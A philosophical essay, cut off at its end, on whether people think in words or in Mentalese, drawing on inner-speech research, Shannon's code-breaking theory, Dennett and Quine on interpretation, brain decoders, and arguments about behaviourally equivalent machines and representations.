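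The percentages count moments, and at any one bleep a person may have a picture, a feeling and half a sentence in her mind. So the person with 80% might, in principle, do most of her reasoning without words, alongside a running verbal commentary. The person with 7% is harder to reconcile with the view that all conscious thinking is verbal. Unless her report is badly wrong, she is either seldom conscious of thinking or often conscious of thinking in something other than words. Her case isn't evidence against unconscious verbal thinking, which we wouldn't expect her reports to show.

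Inner speech may also be useful even if people don't reason in it. Carruthers describes research on children who talk to themselves aloud while they work. They tend to talk more when a task is harder, and those who talk most tend to be better at solving problems. The talk may help them, though more capable children might just talk more. Andy Clark suggests that words can help as pencil and paper help with a long sum, by storing a result so that the thinker can return to it. A child who mutters "blue one next" can use the words to remember what she needs while she looks for the blue piece, whether or not she worked out the order in words. This account requires only that her thoughts can be translated into words.

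### What introspection can reveal

Carruthers made a stronger claim for inner speech in *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*. He argued that much of our conscious thinking is in our own language, because that best explains why it seems to be.

Carruthers's explanation relies on evidence that imagination uses some of the same mental systems as perception. In one kind of experiment, people imagine a capital F and count its right-hand corners. They find this harder when they answer by pointing to a number, which uses vision, than when they answer aloud. When people count the nouns in a sentence they have just heard, speaking the answer interferes more than pointing to it. Carruthers inferred that a person can imagine a sentence with the same systems she uses to hear and understand speech, so the imagined sentence comes with a meaning.

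Carruthers argued that short-term memory briefly holds the image of a sentence a person has heard in her head, which lets her think about her own thought. In his example, a person thinks, "The world is getting warmer", and then, "That thought may have been too hasty". He argued that she doesn't have to work out what she was thinking from her behaviour, as an observer would, because she has just heard it. If he is right, English sentences are the vehicles of many conscious thoughts, which is close to saying that those thoughts and the sentences are identical.

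Introspection can't show that an imagined sentence is itself the thought, because the experience also fits Jackendoff's rival account, in which the words only accompany a thought that never becomes conscious. Even Carruthers conceded that people can't always tell by introspection whether an imagined sentence expresses a judgement or is just idle.

Carruthers could object that the rival view makes inner speech pointless, and that it would be odd for people to spend so much of their lives on something that does nothing. He makes a similar point about pictures in *The cognitive functions of language*. If someone asks what shape the letter A encloses, most of us picture the letter and see a triangle, and hardly anyone would say that the picture played no part in finding the answer. But Clark's account gives inner speech a purpose without making it the medium of thought. As Carruthers describes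 it, a separate brain state carries each thought and produces a sentence, which then helps the thinker remember the thought and build on it.

The case for thinking in words is much stronger for a few tasks. To find a rhyme for "rain", a person has to consider the words themselves, and imagining how they sound is a natural way to do this, just as picturing a capital A is a natural way to find the shape inside it. This doesn't imply that people need words to think about other things, such as the weather.

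Carruthers then proposed a role for language that introspection could not reveal. He suggested that the mind contains specialised systems for particular subjects, and that people use grammatical structures to combine information from different systems. In his account, these structures are logical forms, and a thought generally becomes conscious when the mind adds sounds to them. The hypothesis requires thought to match language in structure only when the thought combines different subjects.

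Varley's patient is hard for this proposal to explain. To predict where the woman will look, he seems to have to combine what he knows about people with what he knows about baskets and boxes, yet he can't use sentences. Carruthers could reply that a specialised system for understanding other people handles both kinds of information, or that the man still has his logical forms. But the first reply reduces the role that the proposal gives to language, because a specialised system would then be combining the information by itself.

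### What the brain's hardware could support

Even if some thoughts have sentence-like structure, the brain may not process them the way Fodor supposed. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, uses findings from neuroscience to argue that it doesn't. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment. It mainly disputes the version of the hypothesis in which the brain manipulates digital symbols, like an ordinary computer.

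A digital code uses a limited set of symbols in definite positions. In the number 407, for example, the 4 means four hundred because it is in the hundreds place. Piccinini argues that neurons don't use such a code. Although a typical neuron either sends an electrical pulse or doesn't, he argues that the rate and timing of the pulses carry the information, and these vary by degrees. Pulses from different neurons also don't line up precisely enough to form a string of symbols. He concludes that the brain doesn't compute with digital symbols and that Fodor's 1975 version of the language of thought is therefore false.

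A defender of Fodor might reply that digital symbols could exist at a higher level of organisation, since computers represent ones and zeros with voltages that also vary by degrees. Piccinini answers that this requires accurate clocks, carefully placed parts and strict control of the whole system, and that there is no evidence of anything like this in the brain. This is a strong objection to the digital version, but it depends on neuroscientists' current understanding of the brain, and he grants that nobody knows precisely how the brain processes language-like representations.

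Piccinini thinks some human thought has a sentence-like structure, because the brain has to represent such structures to process natural language. Large language models also handle these structures, using numbers that vary continuously, so a system doesn't need digital symbols to process sentences.

He thinks a hypothesis limited to inner speech that feels like language is plausible but narrow, and he concludes that something close to it is the only version with good empirical support. In his view, some neural representations match part of the structure of natural language, but only for a limited range of thinking.

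The support may be narrower still. Ruth's brain must represent the grammar of "The door is shut" for her to understand Ben, as Harman and Katz would both agree. But this shows only that she has sentence-like representations while she is listening. When she gets up to check the door, she may be using the same representations or a mental picture of the hall.

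## How far reading a mind resembles breaking a code

Someone watching Ruth get up to check the door has to infer her thoughts from her words and actions, or from a recording of her brain if one is available, much as a code-breaker infers a message from intercepted text. The mathematical theory of code-breaking predicts how much text a code-breaker needs before only one solution remains. To see whether anything similar holds for minds, we have to ask what each term in the theory would stand for.

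### How much text a code-breaker needs

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another letter throughout a message. Suppose the woman at the window wants to send her husband a note that says "it rained last night". The note is the plaintext. Her key is a list of replacements for all 26 letters, such as C for I and J for T, and she uses it to turn the note into the ciphertext CJ WQCKXM ZQFJ KCBVJ. Her husband has the same list and can reverse the replacements. A stranger who intercepts the ciphertext has to work out the list.

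The key to a simple substitution cipher is a list that pairs each letter of the alphabet with its replacement. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded the theory of cryptography in 1949, calculated in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* that a machine trying a million keys a second would take trillions of years to find the right one.

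Code-breakers do far better because they can test part of a key at a time. E and T are common in English, while J and Q are rare, so the most common letters in a long ciphertext probably stand for common letters in the plaintext. Shannon estimated that with 200 letters of ciphertext, counting how often each one occurs reduces the possible keys to about 2 × 10¹⁴. The code-breaker can then guess what one or two letters stand for and check whether the guess makes sense elsewhere in the text. If every test halved the number of remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough.

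A short text may have several solutions. On its own, ZQFJ could mean "last", "rain" or "snow". Shannon worked through an example with a weaker cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. Suppose the ciphertext is FUHDV. One key turns it into CREAS, as in "increase", and another into PERNF. Based on how often each sequence occurs in English, the first three letters are most likely to be PER, at 44%, while CRE has 11%. After four letters, PERN has 63% and CREA has 37%. After the fifth, CREAS is the only plausible reading.

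The unicity distance is the length of ciphertext at which, on average, only one sensible solution remains. It depends on two quantities measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One of the quantities is the key entropy, H(K), which measures the code-breaker's initial uncertainty about the key. If all keys are equally likely, H(K) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. For simple substitution, that is log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits.

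The redundancy, D, measures how predictable the plaintext is. If English used all 26 letters equally often and in random order, each letter would carry log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits. But we can often guess a letter from its neighbours, as with the "u" after "q", so a letter of English carries only about 1.5 bits. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy per letter. Therefore:

unicity distance = H(K) / D = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

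Pommerening gives this calculation in *Theoretical Security*. Shannon used a slightly different one and got about 27 letters. He reported that experiments put the figure between 20 and 30.

The formula works because a wrong key usually produces nonsense. Only about one in 2^(3.2N) strings of N letters is sensible English, so among 2^88.4 keys, about 2^(88.4 − 3.2N) wrong ones should give a sensible message. For 20 letters, that is about 22 million keys, although many of them give the same message because they differ only in letters missing from the text. For 28 letters, the expected number is less than one, and for 40 letters it is about one 800-billionth. The formula is less reliable for very short texts. Pommerening notes that it gives only 1.5 letters for the cipher that shifts the alphabet, whereas FUHDV needed all five.

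No amount of ciphertext is enough to break a one-time pad. The key is a new random letter for every letter of the message, so the ciphertext KXMP could equally well come from "stay" or "flee". Each extra letter gives the code-breaker 3.2 bits of redundancy but adds 4.7 bits of key, so she never has enough redundancy to determine the key. Even simple substitution would be unbreakable if the plaintext had no redundancy, because every key would then produce an equally acceptable message. So a code-breaker depends on what she already knows about the plaintext.

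### What the terms stand for in a mind

An observer could try to read a person's mind from her behaviour or from her brain, and the terms stand for different things in each case.

| Code-breaking | Reading behaviour | Reading a brain recording |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | What she says and does | The recorded activity |
| Plaintext | What she believes and wants | What she is thinking, hearing or doing |
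| Key | Whatever leads from her beliefs and desires to her words and actions | How her brain activity corresponds to what she is thinking, hearing or doing |
| Redundancy | People usually believe what they can see and act sensibly on it | Speech and movement follow familiar patterns |

Behaviour is a poor match for ciphertext. By Shannon's definition, anyone with the key can recover the whole message. The equivalent of a key for Ruth's mind would be knowing exactly how her beliefs and desires lead her to act. Even with that knowledge, we couldn't tell from seeing her shut the door whether she is cold, thinks her grandmother is cold, or wants to end a conversation with someone in the hall. What she does next may help, but many of her thoughts never affect her behaviour. Reading her thoughts from behaviour is like deciphering a text with most of its letters missing.

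The plaintext is also harder to identify in a mind. A code-breaker who recovers "it rained last night" has recovered an English sentence. An observer who sees the woman leave her watering can in the shed may work out that she thinks it rained, but he has recovered only the content of her thought, not whether she thought it in English, Mentalese or a picture. Even if he recovered the content of all her thoughts, he still wouldn't know whether she thinks in the language she speaks.

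Brain activity may itself be the vehicle of a thought, in which case the thought's content is what the activity represents. There would then be no further text for the activity to disguise, as there should be if the brain's coding were the key. The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a similar point in *Intuition Pumps* (2013), where he compares a good interpretation of a brain structure to a programmer's comment on a few lines of code. Such an interpretation is a helpful label, not a translation of a sentence in "Brainish".

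The key may also differ from person to person. A science writer argues in an essay for Edge that each person's life makes their neural code partly idiosyncratic. That would make it harder to apply what researchers learn from one brain to another, but the difficulty wouldn't matter much if they could record enough from each. If the code also changed constantly, the brain would be more like a one-time pad, because older recordings would be little help in decoding new ones. But the code can't change entirely from moment to moment, because people couldn't remember or recognise things unless some of it persisted.

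### Three advantages of a code-breaker

A code-breaker usually knows what language the plaintext is in. Shannon remarked that if the messages came from Martian invaders, the code-breaker's estimates of what they might say would probably be too uncertain to mean anything. We can make better estimates about human beings. David Lewis proposed that an interpreter should start by assuming that a speaker has beliefs and desires much like those the interpreter would have in the same circumstances, and acts reasonably on them. These assumptions play the role that the redundancy of a language plays in code-breaking. For example, if Ruth is facing an open door in good light, she probably believes it is open.

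However, they supply it only for content. We can infer from Ruth's situation what she is likely to believe, but not what a typical sentence of Mentalese looks like. Someone trying to recover the vehicles of her thoughts from her behaviour alone could not rule out any proposed set of symbols and rules that led to the right behaviour. That is like trying to solve a cipher when any string of letters might be a sensible message.

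A code-breaker normally knows that there is a message, but a pattern in the brain that looks like a message may not be one. Dennett mentions a case in which researchers discovered a code in locusts that accurately carries information about the position of the wings. When they blocked this input and substituted random signals, the locusts flew just as well, so they apparently made no use of the information the researchers had decoded. To show that a pattern carries a thought, we therefore have to show that the rest of the brain uses it.

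Finally, a code-breaker can recognise success, because only the right key produces a long stretch of sensible text. An observer can likewise check whether his account of Ruth's beliefs predicts what she does next. He can also ask her, but her answer is more behaviour he has to interpret, and she may be wrong about herself.

### Dennett's neurocryptographer

Dennett examined the comparison in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), which also appears in *Brainstorms* (1981). He imagined a "neurocryptographer" who finds what look like sentences in a person's brain and claims that they are his beliefs. Dennett listed conditions that this brain writing would have to meet. Its symbols must be distinct enough for some instrument to detect. The translated sentences must be largely consistent and must fit what the person evidently believes and wants. Some mechanism must also read the writing and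 connect it to his actions. Otherwise, Dennett says, the discovery might be marvellous, like finding the Lord's Prayer spelled out in freckles on a man's back, but the sentences would not be the person's beliefs.

Anyone who could read brain writing should also be able to write it. Dennett imagines that the neurocryptographer rewires Tom's brain to insert the false belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings, he mentions the brother. The friend then asks the brother's name. Tom may realise that he has no brother, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. He has not acquired the belief in either case. To give it to him, the neurocryptographer would also have to insert many other beliefs that fit with it, perhaps indefinitely many.

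An interpreter who changes his mind about one of Tom's beliefs usually has to change his mind about others too, whereas someone breaking a simple substitution cipher can change one letter of a proposed key and leave the rest alone. But the connections between beliefs also help the interpreter, because they limit the sets of beliefs Tom could plausibly have. If Tom believes he has a brother, he should also have some idea of how old the brother is and when they last met.

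Dennett also doubted that brains could store most beliefs as sentences, because people have endlessly many beliefs, such as Harman's example that 104 + 3 = 107, or that tweed coats are not made of salt. The brain might store a limited number of sentences and derive the rest, but the mechanism that derives them needs information about what follows from what. If the brain stored that information as sentences too, it would need another mechanism to use them, and so on. So the brain must store some information in another form, and many of a person's beliefs may have no stored sentence to find.

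Dennett thought the prospects were better for judgments, the definite thoughts that occur to people one at a time. These might take the form of Harman's analysed sentences. But finding a judgment might not reveal what the person believes. Dennett describes an art critic, Sam, who may believe his son is a good artist or may be deceiving himself out of love. Sam's behaviour fits both hypotheses equally well. Even if the neurocryptographer found that Sam's last judgment on his deathbed was that he had fathered a great artist, this could still be self-deception. Dennett asks whether there must be a fact about which hypothesis is right.

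The brain might not represent things systematically. Nine light bulbs in a row have 512 patterns of on and off, enough to stand for the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, an outsider who works out the rule can read any of them. If someone instead assigned the numbers to the patterns at random, the bulbs would carry just as much information, but an outsider who had learned 100 of the assignments could not predict the rest. The key entropy would be log₂(512!), or about 3,875 bits, compared with 88.4 for simple substitution.

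Dennett argued that if the brain is like this, a translator would have to interpret each representation separately, from its effects on the person's behaviour. If two translations fit the behaviour equally well, the content would be indeterminate. That conclusion seems premature if it is based only on behaviour, since the two translations might imply different brain activity. But evidence from the brain would decide between them only if we already knew how differences in the brain correspond to differences in content.

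### Whether a mind could have two solutions

By 2013, Dennett thought that two radically different interpretations of a person would almost never fit equally well. In *Intuition Pumps*, he cites what he calls the cryptographer's maxim, that if you can find one solution to a puzzle, you have found the only one. Constructing a puzzle with two solutions is possible but takes special effort, because each solution has to satisfy every clue. An interpretation of a person has to satisfy far more constraints, because people have complicated brains and bodies, long histories and constant dealings with the world.

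The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that translation from scratch always has more than one solution. He imagined a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" on other occasions to see whether the speaker agrees. But whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit. A linguist who takes "gavagai" to mean "undetached rabbit part" will therefore predict the same answers as one who takes it to mean "rabbit".

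The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, the word seems to mean the whole rabbit. Quine replies that the phrase translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so the speaker would also say yes if gavagai meant a rabbit part. He concludes that there is no fact about which translation is correct. In a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he says that whether two expressions are alike in meaning has a determinate answer only so far as people's dispositions to speak settle it. He applies the same reasoning to beliefs. Darmstadter (1974), who thinks the thesis is unfounded, quotes him as doubting that it makes sense to ask which of two theories a foreigner really believes if both fit all possible data.

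One of Shannon's examples helps show how Quine and Dennett can both have a point. Suppose a language has only two letters, 0 and 1, and a cipher either leaves them alone or swaps them. If messages contain 1 twice as often as 0, and a ciphertext contains seven 0s and three 1s, the odds are 16 to 1 that the cipher has swapped the letters. More text will usually make the answer clearer. But if messages contain 0 and 1 equally often and in random order, both keys fit any ciphertext equally well, however long it is.

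The cryptographer's maxim applies when ties are accidental, like the one between CREAS and PERNF before the fifth letter. With Quine's alternatives, whenever new evidence seems to favour "rabbit", the translator adjusts another word to compensate, so more evidence of the same kind cannot break the tie. Dennett accepts Quine's principle and says that if two interpretations did pass every test, no deeper fact would show which was right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he still held in 2018 that two interpretations could tie for first place, with no other evidence to decide between them.

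Chomsky objected that Quine had found only the ordinary limits of evidence. Many physical theories can fit the same data, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation is different because it remains undetermined even after we have chosen a theory that fixes all the physical facts. Dolan (1967) argued that Quine's criteria leave out much of the evidence relevant to choosing a translation. Lewis accepted mild indeterminacy, such as whether a word refers to rabbits or to brief stages of rabbits, but denied that two radically different interpretations could both meet all the requirements for a good interpretation. He later added that, other things being equal, a word refers to the more natural of the candidates, and rabbits are more natural than undetached rabbit parts.

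Chomsky's objection is persuasive unless we already accept that facts about meaning have to follow from facts about how people behave. Quine accepted this, but a believer in Mentalese need not. Even so, finding a Mentalese symbol in the speaker's brain that becomes active whenever he sees a rabbit would not settle Quine's question of whether the symbol means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part".

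Which of Quine's rival translations we choose hardly matters for most purposes. Someone who wants to know whether Ruth thinks there is a rabbit in the garden needs to predict what she will say and do, and the rival translations give the same predictions. Quine never denied that people can translate well enough in practice.

### An unread manuscript

Shannon lists the "Roger Bacon" manuscript, now better known as the Voynich manuscript, among the texts into which analysts may have "read a solution". Nobody has produced a reading of this illustrated book, written in an unknown script, that specialists generally accept. It contains well over 100,000 characters, thousands of times the unicity distance for simple substitution in English. If it were English in a simple substitution cipher, code-breakers would have solved it long ago, but they don't know what language it is in, how the writing works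 or even whether the text has any meaning.

Shannon's rule is to trust a solution only if it works for a text considerably longer than the unicity distance. But the distance grows if the solver has more freedom in how he reads the signs. Suppose he claims each sign can stand for either of two letters and picks whichever fits each time. This adds one bit of freedom per sign, which reduces the effective redundancy of English from 3.2 bits to 2.2 and raises the distance to at least 40 letters. If he can choose among ten letters each time, he adds 3.3 bits per sign, which is more than the redundancy of English, so no length of text could confirm his solution.

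Dennett's maxim therefore holds only for solutions with strict rules. If one fixed key turned the whole manuscript into sensible Latin, we could be almost certain that it was right. We would have little reason to believe a vague scheme that made sense of a few lines. The same applies to interpreting people. An observer who explains every surprise by attributing a new secret motive to Ruth can make almost any account of her fit, so the fit is no evidence that the account is right.

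Quine's problem would remain even after a complete decipherment. If the manuscript turned out to be in Latin, we could read it as well as any other Latin text, but his argument about rabbits applies to Latin too. If it were in an unknown language, the translator would be worse off than Quine's linguist, because he could guess that the word beside a drawing of a plant was its name but couldn't point at the leaf and ask the author.

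### Decoding movement without paired examples

Neuroscientists have used a code-breaking method to decode movement from brain activity. Researchers usually train a decoder on examples of brain activity paired with what the person or animal was doing at the time, which is like giving a code-breaker ciphertexts with their plaintexts. Eva Dyer and colleagues (2017) decoded movement without such pairs. According to Scientific American's *Cracking the Brain's Enigma Code*, they relied on the predictable patterns of movements such as walking and reaching, much as wartime code-breakers relied on letter frequencies.

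In outline, the method matches the statistics of brain activity to those of movement. Suppose we plot each reach a person makes as a dot on a chart of direction and speed. If she reaches right more often than left, and seldom reaches down, the dots form a lopsided cloud. We then reduce each moment of her brain activity to a dot on a second chart. If similar activity goes with similar movements, these dots should form a cloud of roughly the same shape, although it may be rotated or flipped. We can turn or flip the second cloud until it matches the first, and then read a movement from each dot. The cloud must be lopsided because if she reached equally often in every direction, every rotation would fit equally well, as both keys do when a language contains 0 and 1 equally often.

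Here the researchers have all three of the code-breaker's advantages. They know how people and animals typically move, they know that the brain activity they are recording is related to movement, and they can check the result against the actual movements. Thoughts are much harder to decode because we have no catalogue of how often people think each kind of thought, and nobody can film a thought to check the answer. So the work shows that code-breaking methods can succeed on brain activity when we can independently observe what that activity encodes.

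Other neuroscientists have compared the brain itself to a code-breaker. During the Second World War, Alan Turing had to work out whether two German messages came from Enigma machines with the same settings. If they did, letters in the same position matched about once in 13 times, and otherwise once in 26. He added up this weak evidence letter by letter until he could decide. Nautilus' *Safecracking the Brain* describes a 2002 proposal by Joshua Gold and Michael Shadlen that the brain adds up signals from many unreliable neurons in a similar way, for example to judge whether dots are moving left or right. If so, a brain solves a kind of code whenever it perceives something, but it works out what is happening in the world, not what anybody is thinking.

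### What brain data leave out

Decoders that produce language come closer to reading thoughts. *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology* (Rainey, 2024) discusses one by Jerry Tang and colleagues. The researchers scanned the brains of seven people listening to recorded stories and paired each person's brain activity with the words being heard. When a participant heard a new story, a language model proposed likely next words. A second model predicted how that participant's brain would respond to each proposal, and the decoder kept the proposals whose predicted responses best matched the recorded brain activity. In one passage, the storyteller was crying and had no shoes or wallet. The decoder's text described a woman crying in a car without her purse or money for petrol. People who read only the decoded text of a story could answer nine of 16 questions about it.

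Rainey argues that the decoder labels brain states but doesn't recover their meaning. He adds that it relies on a language model trained on a large body of text, and so fails a condition proposed by Charles Rathkopf and colleagues in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (2022). They count a prediction as mind reading only if the algorithm that makes it uses only brain data as input.

That condition is too strict if we take the comparison with code-breaking seriously. Breaking any code requires some prior knowledge of the plaintext. Turing needed to know which letters are common in German to read German messages, but he was still reading them. Rainey is right to worry, though, that a language model can write plausible stories on its own. To find out how much the decoder recovers from the brain, we have to compare its output with what it would produce from a recording of somebody hearing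 a different story.

A more fundamental objection is that the content of a thought depends partly on the world outside the head. Philosophers call this view externalism, and its best-known defenders are Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge. Suppose that when Anna thinks "he'll be late again" about her brother Tom, a woman in a distant town is thinking the same words, and her brain is in exactly the same state as Anna's. She also has a brother called Tom, but he is a different man. If only one Tom arrives late, one woman's thought is true and the other's is false. A decoder with only brain data would give the same output for both women, so it couldn't tell which Tom either of them was thinking about.

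Code-breakers face the same limit. Someone who deciphers "meet me at the usual place" has the complete plaintext but still doesn't know where to go. She can find out by following the sender, just as an observer can find out which Tom is Anna's brother. Externalism therefore rules out reading the whole content of a thought from brain data alone, but not from brain data combined with facts about the thinker's life.

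Rainey's own example is Superman, who is also the reporter Clark Kent. Someone who doesn't know this may think that Clark has left the crowd and that Superman has arrived, although both thoughts are about the same man. Her surroundings aren't enough to show how she is thinking of him, but her brain activity might help, because it could differ between the two thoughts. The two Annas differ only in their surroundings, so in their case brain activity isn't enough and the surroundings might help.

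A decoder might still recover what the Annas have in common, roughly the thought that a brother called Tom will be late again. But if one family counts people as late when the soup is served and the other only when it is cold, their brains alone may not be enough to determine even that thought.

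## Whether behaviour can show which inner process produced it

An observer who has no recording of Anna's brain can still collect as much of her behaviour as he likes. To see how much he could learn from it, we begin with machines so simple that we can work out everything they will ever do.

### Two machines with the same answers

The first machine has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. It reads a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. A 1 moves it to the other state, and a 0 leaves it where it is. After each digit it shows "yes" if it is in Even and "no" if it is in Odd, so "yes" means it has read an even number of 1s so far.

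The second machine has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and starts in state 0. An input of 1 moves it up one state, or from state 3 back to state 0, and an input of 0 leaves it where it is. It shows "yes" in states 0 and 2, and "no" in states 1 and 3.

| Digit read | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state machine | Odd | Even | Even | Odd | Even |
| Four-state machine | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
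| Both machines show | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

The second machine's state number is always the remainder from dividing the number of 1s by four. That remainder is even exactly when the number of 1s is even, so the two machines give the same answer after every string, which makes them behaviourally equivalent. Yet anyone who opened them could see that only the four-state machine distinguishes between two 1s and four.

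In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine from its inputs and outputs. If no later input could reveal which of two states the machine is in, the experimenter can treat them as one. Merging states 0 and 2, and states 1 and 3, turns the four-state machine into the two-state one. Moore showed that machines with the same behaviour all reduce in this way to the same smallest machine. At best, experiments identify that smallest machine, and the actual machine may have more states.

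The experimenter can't establish even that much without some prior knowledge. However long she tests, the box may contain a machine that counts the digits it has read and starts giving wrong answers after the billionth. But suppose she knows that the machine has at most *n* states. If two such machines ever give different answers, they will do so on some string shorter than 2*n* digits. For four states, that leaves 254 strings to try. If she restarts the machine before each one and it answers them all correctly, it will answer every string correctly.

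Testing can also destroy the evidence. Moore described a machine in which, for any two states, some experiment can distinguish them, but no single experiment can show which state the machine started in. This is because an input that distinguishes one pair of states puts both states of another pair into the same state. Similarly, if asking Anna whether she expects Tom to be late makes her expect it, her answer doesn't show whether she expected it before.

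Which machines count as equivalent depends on what the experimenter may observe. Suppose one drinks machine takes a coin and lets the customer press either "tea" or "coffee", while another takes the coin and unlocks only one of the buttons, at random. Both allow the same purchases, so an experimenter who learns only which purchases are possible can't tell the machines apart. She can if she presses a button and finds it locked. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) makes a similar point about two machines that the computer scientist Robin Milner discussed. It argues that Milner's experimenter can't tell them apart because their design hides everything except a "yes" or a "no". A stopwatch would be enough to distinguish the two counting machines if the four-state machine paused slightly whenever it went from 3 back to 0.

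### How a description can imitate a picture

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about what happens when a person forms a mental image. Some believed the mind holds something like a picture. Others, including Pylyshyn, believed it holds a description in Mentalese or a similar language. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not show which view was right, although he had defended the second.

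One of his examples is an experiment in which Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. People took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture of it in their heads. On the picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid.

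Anderson then built a theory without mental pictures. In this theory, the mind stores statements about the letter's lines, their lengths, the angles between them, and the letter's tilt. It changes the recorded tilt in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares the result with a stored description. Both theories predict the same answers and response times. Anderson pointed out that changing the tilt slowly is no more arbitrary than turning a mental picture slowly.

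His general argument works for any two codes if each picture has its own description, from which the mind could recover the picture. Let *f* be the conversion from picture to description, *f*⁻¹ the conversion back, and *T* any step that changes one picture into another. The mind with descriptions can match that step with a step *T*\*, which recovers the picture, applies *T* and converts the result back into a description:

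*T*\*(description) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(description)))

Suppose one mind thinks in pictures and another thinks in descriptions of those pictures. Whenever the first mind goes from picture A to picture B, the second goes from the description of A to the description of B. If the second mind also converts its last description back into a picture before choosing a response, the two minds respond identically.

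One objection is that a mind that kept recovering pictures would still be using pictures. Anderson answered that the formula proves only that at least one imitation exists, and that there may be much simpler ones. In the letter example, the simpler one is just to change an angle.

The argument requires only that the two codes can be translated into each other, so it also applies to English and Mentalese. If every analysed English sentence has its own counterpart in Mentalese, a person who thinks in one could behave exactly like a person who thinks in the other. In that case, we can infer from behaviour that people think in English only if we also assume something about what they do with the sentences.

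### What can narrow the choice

Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusions. An obvious objection concerns the theorem's treatment of time. Converting a description into a picture, changing the picture and converting it back should take longer than just changing the picture. To make the times equal, Anderson had to assume that the imitating mind works faster. He admitted that knowledge of the brain might rule this out, but said nobody had enough of that knowledge.

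In practice, reaction times and errors often help show which process produced an answer. Suppose two people multiply 14 by 12 and both get 168. One adds up twelve 14s, and the other multiplies digit by digit, as schools teach. If we change 12 to 92, the first will take far longer and the second won't. The first is also likely to make mistakes of exactly 14, by losing count, while the second may be out by 10 or 100 after forgetting to carry. Someone could still claim that the second person adds up 14s too, but they would need a separate assumption for each result, such as very fast addition to explain the times and misplaced tens to explain the errors.

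Pylyshyn wanted a principled way to rule out such excuses. He agreed that psychologists can test a representation only together with the processes that use it, but he denied that they could adjust those processes freely. He argued that an explanation must separate the mind's fixed architecture from the person's knowledge and goals. The architecture consists of the basic operations that stay the same whatever the person believes or wants, much as a processor's instructions stay the same whatever program it runs. Psychologists have to establish these operations independently and then use the same ones to explain every task.

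Pylyshyn argues that if a person's knowledge can change how a mental operation works, the operation isn't part of the mind's architecture. Stephen Kosslyn had found that when people memorise a map of an island and then shift their attention across it in imagination, they take longer to reach more distant places. He took this to show that mental images have something like spatial distance built in. But when Pylyshyn asked people to say in which direction one imagined place lay from another, the distance between the places didn't affect how long they took. He concluded that Kosslyn's participants took longer because they knew that longer distances take more time to cross, and were imagining crossing them. If so, the times reflect what people know about distance and are weak evidence of how the mind encodes images.

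This is a good reply to the claim that behaviour can never show which inner process produced it. Anderson himself allowed that behaviour might identify the code if someone could justify limits on the range of theories, and a fixed architecture would be such a limit. However, the test is better at ruling out evidence than at providing it. Because the scanning times are sensitive to what people know, they don't support mental pictures, but that doesn't make them evidence for mental sentences.

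Pylyshyn also argued that psychologists should do more than predict behaviour. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn (1998) observes that we can already predict how fast people will accelerate when they fall off a building. Two theories that predict the same movements may explain them differently, and psychologists want the explanation. Anderson, more modestly, thought psychologists should try to build one model that accounts for the evidence, which nobody had yet managed for imagery, and worry less about rivals that can't be told apart from it. Most models are not equivalent, and evidence can still refute them.

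Simplicity and efficiency may help to choose among the remaining theories, but they can favour different ones. One code for everything is simpler than several, but several may be more efficient. Anderson noted that designers of an advanced programming language had added special formats for grids and strings of text because programs ran slowly when they had to store everything as lists. By analogy, he found it plausible that people have separate codes for what they see, for sequences of words and for abstract statements.

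Anderson saw some promise in measuring how people's speed varies with the material. Cooper and Peter Podgorny had found that people recognise a shape with 24 corners as quickly as one with 6, while more complex verbal material seemed to take longer to match. To explain this with a single code, one would have to assume that the mind works below its full speed when it deals with words. But the finding was not secure, because the incorrect shapes differed from the correct ones at more corners when the shapes were complex, so people could have spotted the difference while remembering a smaller share of the shape. Anderson expected that such research might eventually show how many codes there are, but not what they are like.

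He agreed that direct evidence from the brain would be better, but the evidence he had was inconclusive. For example, the right half of the brain seemed to be better at spatial tasks, but it might store descriptions and just be better at using them for those tasks. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, sees a deeper problem for theorists who say that a computational state need not correspond to any regular kind of brain state. He doubts that the evidence available to cognitive scientists can confirm such models at all. If the same Mentalese symbol could be a different sort of brain state on each occasion, a researcher would have trouble finding it even in a complete recording of the brain. A defender of Mentalese therefore has reason to expect some regularity, at least within one person.

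### The behavioural case for Mentalese

In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum make the most ambitious recent case that the mind uses a language of thought. They accept that it also uses images, maps and other formats.

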